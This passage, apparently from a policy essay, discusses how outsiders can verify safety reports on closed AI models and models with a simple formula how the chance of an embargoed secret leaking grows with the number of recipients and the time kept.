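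Another objection is that outsiders can't check closed models. For two years other specialists could not tell whether the botulinum toxin was new, and readers of a safety report are in much the same position. Outside testers can repeat some of a developer's measurements, and SB 53 gives employees some protection if they expose a false report. Neither fully replaces being able to download a model and examine it freely. Developers could make their models easier to check by giving independent researchers deep access on the company's own machines, and by preserving old models so that others can repeat the tests.

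Secrets also leak. The PHP embargo broke two days early, and Arnon's team was worried enough about hackers to delete emails that might contain sensitive information. If each of N recipients has a chance q of leaking a secret in any month, the chance that it survives for t months is

(1 − q)^(N × t)

With q at half a per cent, ten recipients have about a 61 per cent chance of keeping a secret for ten months, and fifty have about an 8 per cent chance. If the fifty need to keep it for only two months, their chance is also about 61 per cent, because the formula depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the time.

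An embargo has to keep the details secret only until the defence is ready, so a leak after that does much less harm. Embargoes therefore suit software repairs better than vaccines, which take longer to develop. When many people have to prepare, most can work from a warning or a finished update without seeing the dangerous details, as DNA companies can when they install new screening software.
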